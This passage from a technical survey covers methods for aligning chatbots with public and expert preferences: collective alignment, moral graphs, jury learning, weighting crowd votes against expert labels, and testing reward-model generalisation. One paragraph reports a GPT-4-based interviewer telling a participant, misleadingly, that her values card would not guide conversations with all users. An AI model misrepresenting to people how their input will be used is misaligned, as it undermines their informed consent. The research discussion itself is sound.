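OpenAI began with particular answers instead of general rules. It wanted to know whether people's preferences matched its existing Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored a prepared rubric and wrote their own rubric items.

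OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. The disagreements mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Participants judged answers and did not review the Model Spec itself, so the 80% doesn't mean that four-fifths of the public approve of the document. GPT-5 had also learned from human preferences in its earlier training, so it may have picked popular answers even where the written rules favoured different ones. That would make the rules look closer to public opinion than they are.

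OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the participants' rankings and reasons, drafted changes, and had a language model check whether those reasons supported them. In the other, a language model drafted the changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method can handle far more data, but it missed some subtleties. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method overlooked.

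OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some proposals only clarified wording where participants and OpenAI already agreed on the substance, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI was less willing to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, which app developers and users can't override.

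Reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably infer what a user intended. Participants had little chance to weigh such risks. For example, someone ranking four replies to a request for a campaign message doesn't see the million versions that could be aimed at different voters.

OpenAI also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company names collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

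### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that looking for widely shared statements produces vague ones. The public constitution includes, for instance, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". They also object that averaging ignores what people learn from experience. They propose moral graph elicitation instead, in which participants judge which values are wiser in a given situation.

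They tried it with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old son wouldn't do his homework, and the last asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The procedure then worked as follows:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what matters in answering the request, often by asking about choices from the participant's own life.
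2. It condenses the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity" includes signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide someone towards their passions.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants decide whether that person became wiser.
4. If most of them say yes, the program draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.
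5. The program ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, in which an arrow from a high-scoring value counts for more.

In the homework case, participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity produces it more effectively. They saw no such gain in moving between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which are different goods.

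An invented extension shows how the ranking works. Suppose that participants also judge curiosity wiser than offering rewards, and judge finding out what is troubling the boy wiser than curiosity. Give every value 1 point, and let each pass 85% of its total along its arrow:

- Discipline: 1
- Rewards: 1
- Curiosity: 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7
- Finding out what is wrong: 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 = 3.3

"Finding out what is wrong" ranks first, even though it has only one arrow pointing to it and "curiosity" has two, because its arrow comes from "curiosity", which already has a high score. A parent who learned this value through hard experience could get it ranked first without showing any credentials, provided that other people recognise it as an improvement.

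Klingefjord and colleagues looked for this effect in the abortion case. They found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants most often named the value "Informed Autonomy", in about 13 conversations (22%). As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and most of the people with relevant experience named something else.

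The "expertise" here is also experience of facing a decision, not medical knowledge, so the method suits questions of value better than questions of fact.

The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair place in it. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. They suggest having people or a language model rate answers by how well they fit the highest-ranked value for the situation. A reward model could then be trained on these ratings. Until someone compares such a model with others, the participants' approval applies only to the graph, not to any chatbot's behaviour.

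### Choosing whose labels count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each already rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each of the thousands of annotators would rate a new comment, whereas ordinary training teaches a model the majority's view. The predictions draw on each annotator's past ratings and details such as age, race and politics.

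The developer then describes who should fill the twelve jury seats. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

Suppose a comment mocks people who pray. In this invented example, the model predicts an average rating of 1.3 from annotators who consider religion important and 0.8 from the others, and an average above 1 counts as toxic:

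| Religious jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1.05 | Toxic |
| 5 | 7 | 1.01 | Toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | Not toxic |

Changing two seats on the jury reverses the verdict. The program can search for the smallest change that does this, so a developer can see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The method's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

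These jurors' ratings are still predictions, and the real people never see or discuss the comment. Averaging over many juries reduces the effect of errors about individual jurors, but not the effect of an error about a whole group. In the example above, overestimating all the religious annotators' ratings by 0.2 points would change the evenly split jury's verdict from "not toxic" to "toxic".

The same approach could work for a medical reward model if the dataset recorded who the judges were. A developer might give four seats to cardiologists, four to patients on blood thinners and four to relatives who care for them. Anyone could then see how much authority the cardiologists had, though the developer would still have to justify giving them a third of the seats.

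### Who gets asked

The thousand Polis participants each voted on only a few dozen statements, so each statement received an average of about 140 votes, with perhaps 50 from the smaller opinion group. If 85% of those 50 agree, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Chance therefore decided whether some statements near the cut-off were included.

Huang and colleagues also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter drew more junk responses. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT haven't read about or discussed it, and they may be warier of chatbots or less interested in them. OpenAI's participants came from many more countries but had to read English. Both teams acknowledge that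 their samples don't represent everyone their models affect.

### What the organisers decide

Organisers can also influence participants' responses through what they show them. Huang and colleagues started the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They argue that these probably made little difference among 275 statements, because mainly the earliest voters would have seen more of them. They also concede that participants might have voted differently after seeing how each rule would affect a chatbot's answers. OpenAI's participants saw answers, but OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied all four answers to each. Participants also wrote their own rubric items, which gave them some way to ask for something none of the four answers offered.

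The moral graph is more exposed to this objection because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and suggest using participants' real experiences instead. They consider it a good sign that the graph contained only one small loop, in which the arrows lead back to their starting point. But if GPT-4 usually wrote each story in one direction, the stories may have caused some of that consistency. Showing some participants an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction would test this.

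The interviews can also misrepresent what people meant. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot turned her views into a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to guide a model's answers to other people. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted it.

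### Majorities and minorities

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues point in reply to the consensus score, which stops the larger opinion group from outvoting the smaller one. This protects a minority only if it is big enough, and votes distinctively enough, to form its own group. Suppose 30 people with a rare disability all belong to the smaller group and reject a statement that everyone else supports. Agreement in their group falls to 92%, and the statement still passes easily.

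OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared, and left their disagreements for later research. Jury learning lets a developer give a small group any number of jury seats if the dataset includes enough of its members, but someone has to notice that the group has a stake in the question.

### Freedom to ignore the result

None of these procedures binds the developer. Huang and colleagues told participants that their rules would directly instruct a chatbot, and trained a research model on those rules, but the procedure didn't require Anthropic to use the public constitution in its products. OpenAI decided which proposals to accept and didn't check the final wording with the participants. This is a serious weakness if developers consult the public to get its consent.

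OpenAI has a reasonable defence for rejecting some proposals, since its reviewers considered dangers that participants couldn't see in single conversations. However, a company would give the same defence if it had rejected a proposal for being inconvenient. OpenAI published its data, so outsiders can at least look for patterns the company passed over. OpenAI could also take the rejected proposals back to participants, explain the risks and ask whether they had changed their minds.

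Jury learning gives developers even more freedom, because they can try different juries until they get the verdict they want. Gordon and colleagues present it as progress when the developer is well-intentioned, and describe a site owner who invites community members to test juries and agree on one. A developer who wanted outsiders to trust the choice could publish the jury's composition before running it on any disputed cases.

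## Combining a small expert set with a large pool of votes

Jury learning needs a dataset in which the people whose judgement the developer wants have already rated many items. A developer is more likely to have a few hundred comparisons from experts and a million votes from users. Pooling them in one training set wastes most of the experts' work, because 300 expert comparisons among a million votes make up 0.03% of the data. Where the two groups disagree, the reward model will learn what the users prefer.

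In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) experiments, adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model. The team then filtered a pool of 16 million pairs with the help of fewer than 20 trained annotators, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per annotated pair. A model trained on 290,000 of the filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size. A small amount of careful judgement can therefore help a lot when it is used to guide how the rest of the data is used, and there are several ways to do this.

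### Training on the votes first and the expert pairs afterwards

The easiest method is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a reward model on the votes and then continues training it on the expert pairs alone. This needs one short extra run and no information about who cast which vote, so it is sensible to try first.

Training on the votes first and then on the expert pairs can fail because a few hundred pairs do little to constrain a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Many parameter settings would fit the expert pairs, and training tends to find one close to where it started. If the model learned from the votes to favour long answers, it can learn to match the experts' judgements about heart drugs and still favour long answers on everything else.

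A small expert set might be more useful for choosing which votes to train on than for training itself. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, explain why with a proof for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. In their setting, half of the plentiful labels contain a small systematic error, and there are fewer trusted examples than features to learn. Fine-tuning on the trusted examples leaves some of the error in place, however many plentiful labels there are. Using the trusted examples to pick which plentiful labels to train on removes the error as the pool grows. The proof assumes that someone can search every possible subset of the pool, which nobody can do in practice.

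### Weighting judges by their reliability

A developer might give more weight to the votes of more careful voters. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It needs no expert labels because it estimates each voter's reliability from the pattern of agreement among voters. This requires several voters to label each item and each voter to label many items.

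The program starts with a provisional verdict on every item, such as the majority's, and counts how often each judge matched it. It then uses those accuracy estimates to revise the verdicts. Say that one judge seems to be right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and that the first prefers A while the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, and the judges err independently, the odds in favour of A are:

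(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

A therefore has an 80% chance of being the better answer, although it lost the vote. The program credits the first judge with 0.8 of a correct verdict and the others with 0.2 each, then re-estimates each judge's accuracy across all the items. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The full method keeps a table for each judge, recording how often the judge gives each label for each true answer. The table can capture habits such as calling too many ties. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when judges make different kinds of errors. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates how hard each item is and assigns even good judges a higher chance of error on hard items.

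Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to preference pairs for training chatbots. After estimating the judges' reliability, they also weight each pair by how strongly the reliable judges agree, because ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. The weight never falls below one half, even when the judges are evenly split, so a unanimous pair can count at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

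Both of these need several judges per item, which votes on a chatbot's answers rarely have. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get round this by using the model in training as another judge. If an annotator is right with probability η, and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability p of being the better answer, the chance that the label is correct is:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

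When the model gives an annotator's choice a 20% chance of being the better response, the label still has a 69% chance of being correct if the annotator is 90% reliable. If the annotator is 60% reliable, that chance falls to 27%, and training mostly pushes the model toward the other response.

Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, the dataset with two crowdworkers and two experts per pair, estimating a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. A small Llama model trained this way won 44.4% of its comparisons on an automatic test, up from 39.3% with ordinary training. A language model judged the comparisons, so the gain doesn't show that the trained model moved closer to MultiPref's experts. The method also gained up to seven points on data that didn't record who gave each label, where the researchers treated all the labels as one annotator's. Much of the benefit may therefore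 come from discounting odd labels rather than from distinguishing good annotators from bad ones.

The most serious weakness of these methods is that they treat agreement as a sign of reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) makes this problem explicit with a method built for simulated robots. The method multiplies the score gap between two options by a trust value for each judge. This value can be positive, near zero, or negative for a judge who consistently prefers the worse option, in which case the program reverses that judge's labels. But if every score and every trust value changes sign, the predictions stay the same, so the labels alone can't show which group prefers the worse options. The method starts by trusting everyone equally, which lets the larger group set the direction. In simulations, it chose correctly about 99% of the time when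 reliable judges were the majority.

That does little to help a developer who hired experts because most voters make the same mistake. If a pool consists largely of questions on which 500 users miss a drug interaction and five pharmacists spot it, the program will rate the pharmacists as unreliable. Cao and colleagues warn of a similar problem when the starting model is very inaccurate, because it will then assign high confidence to the wrong labels. A reward model already trained on the users' votes would have this problem.

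Expert labels can supply the missing direction. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates for two language models that classified code comments. A developer could likewise set the starting estimate of each voter's accuracy to how often that voter agrees with the expert panel. The estimates could still drift back towards the majority in later rounds, so holding the experts' verdicts fixed throughout seems safer.

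Even then, the program needs to see enough of each voter. *PEBS* (2026) uses a standard remedy for thin data, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the average and keeps only this share of the rater's apparent difference from it:

τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much raters really vary, and V is the uncertainty about this rater. If V is nine times τ², the estimate keeps a tenth of the difference. Someone who votes two or three times on Arena would have a very large V, so the program would treat nearly all occasional voters alike.

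### Sending selected items to experts

A developer can instead leave most labels to the voters and have experts label the questions where they are most likely to change the result. In an invented example, voters mislabel 5% of recipe questions and 35% of dosage questions, while pharmacists mislabel 3% and 8%. A pharmacist's label costs $10 and prevents, on average, 0.02 errors on a recipe question and 0.27 on a dosage question, so preventing one error costs $500 for recipes and about $37 for dosages.

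*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) learns a rule of this kind for two AI judges, one of which costs more because it reasons at greater length. The program learns from human-labelled examples to predict how likely each judge is to be right about a given item. It uses the more expensive judge only when the expected drop in error exceeds a threshold that depends on the budget. MultiPref is a dataset collected for research on a related choice, whether a person or an AI model should label each pair.

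Learning such a rule takes a good number of items that both kinds of judge have labelled. Choosing items on which models disagree requires fewer labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, following an early version of the experts' written rules. The experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons, and a language model rewrote the rules accordingly. Models that followed the new rules matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for rules that the experts had revised by hand over six months. The procedures also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be due only to targeting disagreement, but the experts evidently achieved a lot in a few hours.

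If experts review only the answers that voters disagree about, they will miss the mistakes that every voter makes. If every voter likes an answer that recommends ibuprofen to a woman on a blood thinner, no expert will see it.

Selecting which comparisons to label can also fail to help. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several selection methods, mainly with a simulated judge that always preferred the option with the higher true reward. On real crowd labels, none of the methods did better by choosing its comparisons than by picking them at random, perhaps because the annotators wanted different things. A method that looks for the most informative comparison may keep choosing ones that divide people, where another answer does not resolve the disagreement.

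Some of the expert budget should go to items picked at random. Random items can expose mistakes that all the voters share. They are also the only ones that give a fair estimate of how often experts and voters disagree, since items chosen for being contentious would exaggerate the rate.

### Learning a weight for every vote

The most elaborate option gives each vote its own weight and adjusts the weights until a model trained on the votes agrees with the experts. The program doesn't need to know who voted or why. Driss and colleagues developed a version that works for large pools, with the expert pairs as the target set:

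1. Give every vote a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted votes for part of a training run, typically a tenth.
3. Measure the model's loss on the target set.
4. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each vote had counted slightly more during the training just completed.
5. Lower the weight of votes that increased the loss and raise the weight of votes that reduced it, never going below zero.
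6. Continue training with the new weights. At the end of the run, reset the model but keep the weights, and start again.

Step 4 is the difficult one because the program has to differentiate backwards through the training, from the loss on the target set to the weight of every vote. The result is called a metagradient.

A toy reward model shows what it measures. The model scores an answer as a × accuracy + b × length, with a and b starting at zero, and training adds each vote's weight times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. One voter, with weight w₁, chose the more accurate of two equally long answers, which adds w₁ to a. Another, with weight w₂, chose an answer that was one unit longer but one unit less accurate, which subtracts w₂ from a and adds w₂ to b. In the target set, an expert preferred an answer that was one unit more accurate and one unit shorter. The model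 scores the expert's choice above the alternative by:

a − b = (w₁ − w₂) − w₂ = w₁ − 2w₂

With both weights at 1, the gap is −1, so the model scores the wrong answer higher and has a loss of 1.31. Raising w₁ by 0.1 would lower the loss to 1.24, while raising w₂ by 0.1 would increase it to 1.46. The program therefore raises w₁ and lowers w₂. At 1.5 and 0.5, the model ranks the answers as the expert did, and the loss is 0.47. The program can lower w₂ without any label showing that the second voter was swayed by length, because counting that vote makes the model worse at predicting the expert's choice.

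In the main experiment, the pool was 155,577 votes from Arena. The target set had 6,796 preference pairs in science, mathematics and programming (STEM), and the test set had another 6,796. Some of these pairs came from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, where Scale AI's annotators had relevant degrees or work experience, and others from a mathematics dataset that pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones. The test loss was 0.663 after ordinary training on the votes and 0.557 after training with the learned weights.

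A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, so ordinary training on Arena votes, with a loss of 0.663, had taught the model very little about these pairs. A model would get 0.663 by giving the right answer a 51.5% chance every time, and 0.557 by giving it a 57.3% chance. That is a real improvement, but still far from reliable. Loss depends on both how often the model picks the right answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore be better calibration, since a model that makes the same mistakes less confidently also has a lower loss.

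Among methods that rate each vote once and discard the worst ones, the best reached 0.619 in a comparison where learned weights reached 0.578. Looking only one training step ahead, an older way to set the weights that takes less computation, also did worse.

The most useful result for someone with a small budget comes from Driss and colleagues, who found that setting aside 250 expert STEM pairs to steer the weights and training on the rest gave lower test loss than training on all of them. They used a pool of about 33,000 votes and between roughly 1,700 and 6,796 STEM pairs, and the result held for every number of STEM pairs they tried. The paper describes training on all the pairs as fine-tuning in one place and ordinary training in another, so it isn't clear whether those pairs were used after the votes or mixed in with them. Even the smallest set of STEM pairs was several times larger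 than the 300 comparisons a hospital might collect, and the steering method used 100 further pairs to decide when to stop training.

Stopping the weight adjustments at the right time matters because there are far more weights than target pairs. In one experiment with 3,000 target pairs, the first few adjustments improved the test loss, but later ones only improved the fit to the target set. One remedy is to compute each weight from the text of the prompt and its two answers, with a formula that has 4,609 parameters regardless of the number of votes. On a pool of about 45,000 votes, this worked about as well as a separate weight for each vote, and the developer can apply the same formula to new votes without repeating the heavy computation.

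The method also helped when the researchers added 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulation. The program gradually lowered the weights of these examples without access to the flags. When the researchers replaced some human votes with labels from an AI model, weighting made the mixture more useful than the human votes alone.

Most of these experiments used a reward model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Weights learned on it also improved models of up to seven billion parameters. But the tests measured only how well reward models predicted labels and ranked AI systems, so they don't show that a chatbot trained with such a reward model would give better answers.

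Four of the seven researchers, including Arena's chief executive, list Arena as an affiliation, and it would benefit if its votes were good material for training specialised reward models. One of the two target sets, called Expert, consists of Arena votes on expert-level prompts. The results on this set show that the method can adapt a reward model to harder questions, but they don't measure agreement with vetted experts, for which the STEM results are better evidence.

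### Correcting a win rate

A developer who only wants to know how often experts would prefer one chatbot to another doesn't need to train a new reward model. They can use a small set of expert judgements to correct the rate measured from the votes.

In an invented case, chatbot A beats chatbot B in 62% of 10,000 votes. On a separate random sample of 200 items, the developer collects both a voter's and an expert's choice:

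| | Expert prefers A | Expert prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter prefers A | 94 | 32 |
| Voter prefers B | 8 | 66 |

A wins 126 of the 200 with voters (63%) and 102 with experts (51%), and the two groups disagree on 40 items (20%). On this sample, voters favour A by 12 points more than experts do. Applying the same correction to the large pool gives:

62% + (51% − 63%) = 50%

The voters' clear winner is no better than level once the experts' preferences are the standard.

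The variance of this estimate comes from the votes and the correction. The 10,000 votes contribute 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000, or about 0.00002. The difference between expert and voter is −1 on 16% of items, +1 on 4% and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12², or 0.1856. Dividing by 200 items gives the correction's much larger contribution, 0.00093. The total variance is about 0.00095, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. A developer using only expert labels would need about 263 of them for the same precision, since 0.25 / 263 is also about 0.00095.

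So 10,000 votes were worth about 63 extra expert labels. The developer can get more out of them by applying only part of the voters' adjustment:

experts' rate on the 200 + λ × (voters' rate on the 10,000 − voters' rate on the 200)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction. The best λ depends on how closely votes track expert judgements, and would be zero if the two were unrelated. Here it is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 50.4%, as precise as one from about 318 expert labels.

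Collecting more votes would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the two versions would be worth about 269 and 322 expert labels, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 shared items. The uncorrected votes look more precise than either version, with a margin of error of one point around 62%, compared with six points around the corrected 50%. But the one-point margin only measures uncertainty about the voters' preferences, and the developer wants to estimate the experts' preferences.

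Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced it in 2023 for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model, and votes can take the place of the predictions. It works even if the votes are badly biased, because the developer can measure the bias on the shared items. But those items have to be a random sample of the same kind of questions as the large pool. If the experts get mostly medical questions and the pool is mostly about programming, the 12-point difference measured on the shared items may be wrong for the pool.

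The correction also applies only to the average, so it doesn't show which of the 10,000 votes an expert would reverse. The overall figure could still be 12 points if voters and experts agreed about nearly all recipes and disagreed about half of the drug questions. A reward model also needs to rank each chatbot's own answers correctly. Lowering the score of every answer from chatbot A would correct its win rate but leave its answers in the same order, so a dangerous answer would still outrank a safe one if voters had preferred it.

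A developer can calculate a separate correction for each subject, but dividing the expert labels this way soon leaves too few per subject. With 40 shared items per subject and the same rate of disagreement, each correction would have a margin of error of about 13 points, which is larger than the correction.

### Treating the experts as right

These methods all assume that the expert set is right. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the expert judgements, routing uses them to override the vote, learned weighting gives more weight to votes that help to predict them, and the win-rate correction subtracts any difference from them. Reliability weighting without experts treats the judges' consensus as correct in the same way. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume a "latent true preference" behind each comparison. They add that this isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but their calculation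 still counts every departure from that preference as an error by the judge.

For facts, this is a reasonable assumption, since reducing the weight of votes that contradict pharmacists about drug interactions mostly removes mistakes.

Weighting votes this way is much harder to defend when the votes express values. Suppose the doctors who supply the target set prefer answers that urge a reluctant patient to keep taking her pills, while most families in the pool prefer answers that leave the choice to her. The program would lower the weight of the families' votes because they make the doctors' choices harder to predict. It would also lower the weight of votes unrelated to medicine if they trained the model to show a similar respect for people's choices. The developer could still truthfully say that the reward model had learned from 155,577 votes by the public, even though a few hundred pairs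 from doctors had determined how much each vote counted.

The experts may also disagree with each other. If half of a psychiatric panel wants explicit disclaimers and the other half doesn't, the program will weight the votes to fit a mixture of the two views, and the weights will depend on how many pairs each psychiatrist labeled.

Part of the remedy is to find out what the disagreements are about before correcting them. In the win-rate example, the developer could ask the experts to explain the 40 items where they and the voters disagreed. Perhaps voters had missed a factual error in 24 of the 32 items where only the voter preferred A, and in 4 of the 8 where only the expert did. Correcting only those items would lower A's win rate by (24 − 4) / 200, or 10 points, to 52%. The other two points would reflect differences in taste or values, which the developer should settle openly. This method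 relies on the experts to recognise which of their objections are factual, so someone outside the profession should check their explanations.

Asking people twice also helps. Ghafouri and colleagues propose separating the variation in judgements that comes from inconsistent answers from the variation that comes from people who are consistent but disagree. Giving inconsistent votes less weight is fairly easy to justify. But a user who gives the same answer in different words a week later, and still disagrees with the panel, has a preference. Calling it an error requires an argument about facts or authority that the program can't provide.

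A developer could also preserve the differences between judges. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) weight judges by their pattern of agreement and use the same calculation to detect a minority that consistently wants something else. They tested the method on simulated users, and it assumes that a majority shares one goal. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that filters for noisy labels don't deal with judges who apply different criteria, and that a single reward model averages those criteria. Their model, built for simulated robots, has four scoring components and learns how to combine them for each case. It still produces one final score, so some compromise between criteria remains.

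The method does not require the target set to come from experts. A hospital could learn one set of weights from its doctors' comparisons and another from its patients', using the same pool of votes. Votes that receive less weight under both target sets are probably mistakes or spam, but those that receive less weight only under the doctors' set are worth reviewing before discarding, because they may reflect patients' disagreement with their doctors about what matters.

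## Testing where expert-derived values generalise poorly

A hospital that trains a reward model on its pharmacists' judgements will use it to score answers unlike any the pharmacists saw, including answers meant for patients, answers about other subjects and answers from chatbots not yet built. The usual check is a poor guide to how well the model will score these. The developer sets aside some preference pairs at random, trains on the rest, and counts how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score in the pairs set aside. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this measure, counting a tie as half right, and lists five other papers that do the same.

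A random test set can reveal that a model has only memorised its training pairs. But the same pharmacists judged the training and test pairs, which cover the same subjects and use answers from the same chatbots. Suppose one pharmacist judged all the questions about painkillers and always chose the answer that opened with a warning. The model can learn that rule in training and do well on that pharmacist's test pairs, although the other pharmacists might not care where the warning goes.

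### Leaving out whole groups

A more demanding test leaves out everything that comes from the same source. To see how the model copes with new raters, the developer removes every judgement by some of the pharmacists before training and tests the model on those. The developer can do the same with a population of readers, a medical field or an AI system. In an invented example with 12 pharmacists, the results might be:

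| Test pairs (invented figures) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pairs from the same pharmacists | 78% |
| Pairs judged by pharmacists left out of training | 70% |
| Pairs judged by lay users | 61% |

The random test would overstate the model's accuracy by 8 points for a new pharmacist and by 17 points for a lay user.

Whether 61% is a bad result depends on how often lay users agree with one another. Suppose two of them pick the same answer 65% of the time. If users split in the same proportions on every pair of answers, the split must be about 77 to 23, because 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. A perfect model would always pick the majority's answer and match a single user 77% of the time. But users might instead be unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which also produces 65% agreement. In that case, no model could match a single user more than 65% of the time. So 61% could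 be 16 points below the best possible result or only 4, and the developer needs several lay judgements on some of the same pairs to find out which.

The number of raters also limits the test's precision. If the developer leaves out three pharmacists and the model agrees with them 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the average is 70% with a standard error of nearly 6 points, however many pairs each of them judged. It is better to train 12 models, each leaving out a different pharmacist, and test each model on the pharmacist it left out. With the same spread of results, the standard error would fall to about 3 points.

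Each test should change only one thing. If the lay users also ask about different subjects, a drop in accuracy could come from the users or from the subjects. New questions alone can also lower accuracy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to pick the correct one of two answers. Nearly all of these judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. Developers should therefore keep all the labels for a question on the same side of the train-test split.

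Developers can sometimes predict a failure before they pay for new labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, all on the same test. Accuracy depended on how well the training pairs covered the kinds of comparison in the test and on how widely the model separated the scores. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the result doesn't show how well the models agree with people.

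### New raters

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant described rater overfitting in language datasets where a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models often did worse on examples by workers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Writing reveals more of a person's habits than choosing between two answers does, so the finding applies most directly to expert edits and expert-written rubrics.

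Preference pairs can also reflect a rater's habits, especially when a developer assigns questions by specialty. If a psychiatrist who insists on disclaimers judges all the questions about addiction, the reward model may learn to favour disclaimers in answers about addiction. The model would still score well on the random test, because the same psychiatrist judged the test pairs. The developer could detect the problem only by having another psychiatrist judge answers about addiction.

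Standard practice makes this hard to check. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), developers usually merge annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar rule, assuming that everybody wants the same thing. Once a dataset contains only the merged labels, nobody can leave out one expert's judgements to run the check. A developer should keep an anonymous identifier with every judgement, have several experts judge each subject, and limit how many labels each expert supplies.

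Vote-trained models have less of this problem, because visitors to a site like Arena cast only a few votes each on average. A company that collects votes from its own customers may still have a few who vote every day, and it should run the same test on those customers.

### New audiences

Experts tend to judge an answer by what a competent colleague would expect. A pharmacist may prefer the answer that lists every interaction and gives the exact risk, while a patient needs to know which pill to skip tonight. A model trained on the pharmacist's preferences would then apply a professional standard to answers for patients who can't use them. Similarly, a teacher may reward the most complete solution even though a pupil might learn more from a hint.

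The best evidence comes from emotional support. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the crowd's ratings matched those of the people who had asked for help better than the experts' ratings did. Professional and lay tastes in writing may also differ, though the evidence is indirect. These findings don't show how much pharmacists and patients would differ, and the two groups may agree about a clear warning.

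One remedy is to write different criteria for different readers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test with 1,004 cases written for patients, families and other lay readers and 1,496 for health professionals. Each case has its own criteria, matched to the intended reader. But physicians wrote the medical criteria for both kinds of case, so the lay criteria still reflect what physicians think lay readers need.

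A preference vote by patients wouldn't fully settle this, because patients can like an answer they have misunderstood. The developer could instead ask them what they would do after reading it. If most patients who read the answer pharmacists preferred can't say when to go to hospital, the answer has failed, whatever either group thinks of its style. Similarly, the developer could give pupils a new exercise a day after they read an answer.

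Conversely, a model trained on visitors' votes can be a poor guide for specialists, as Driss and colleagues found when they tested one on technical questions.

### New places

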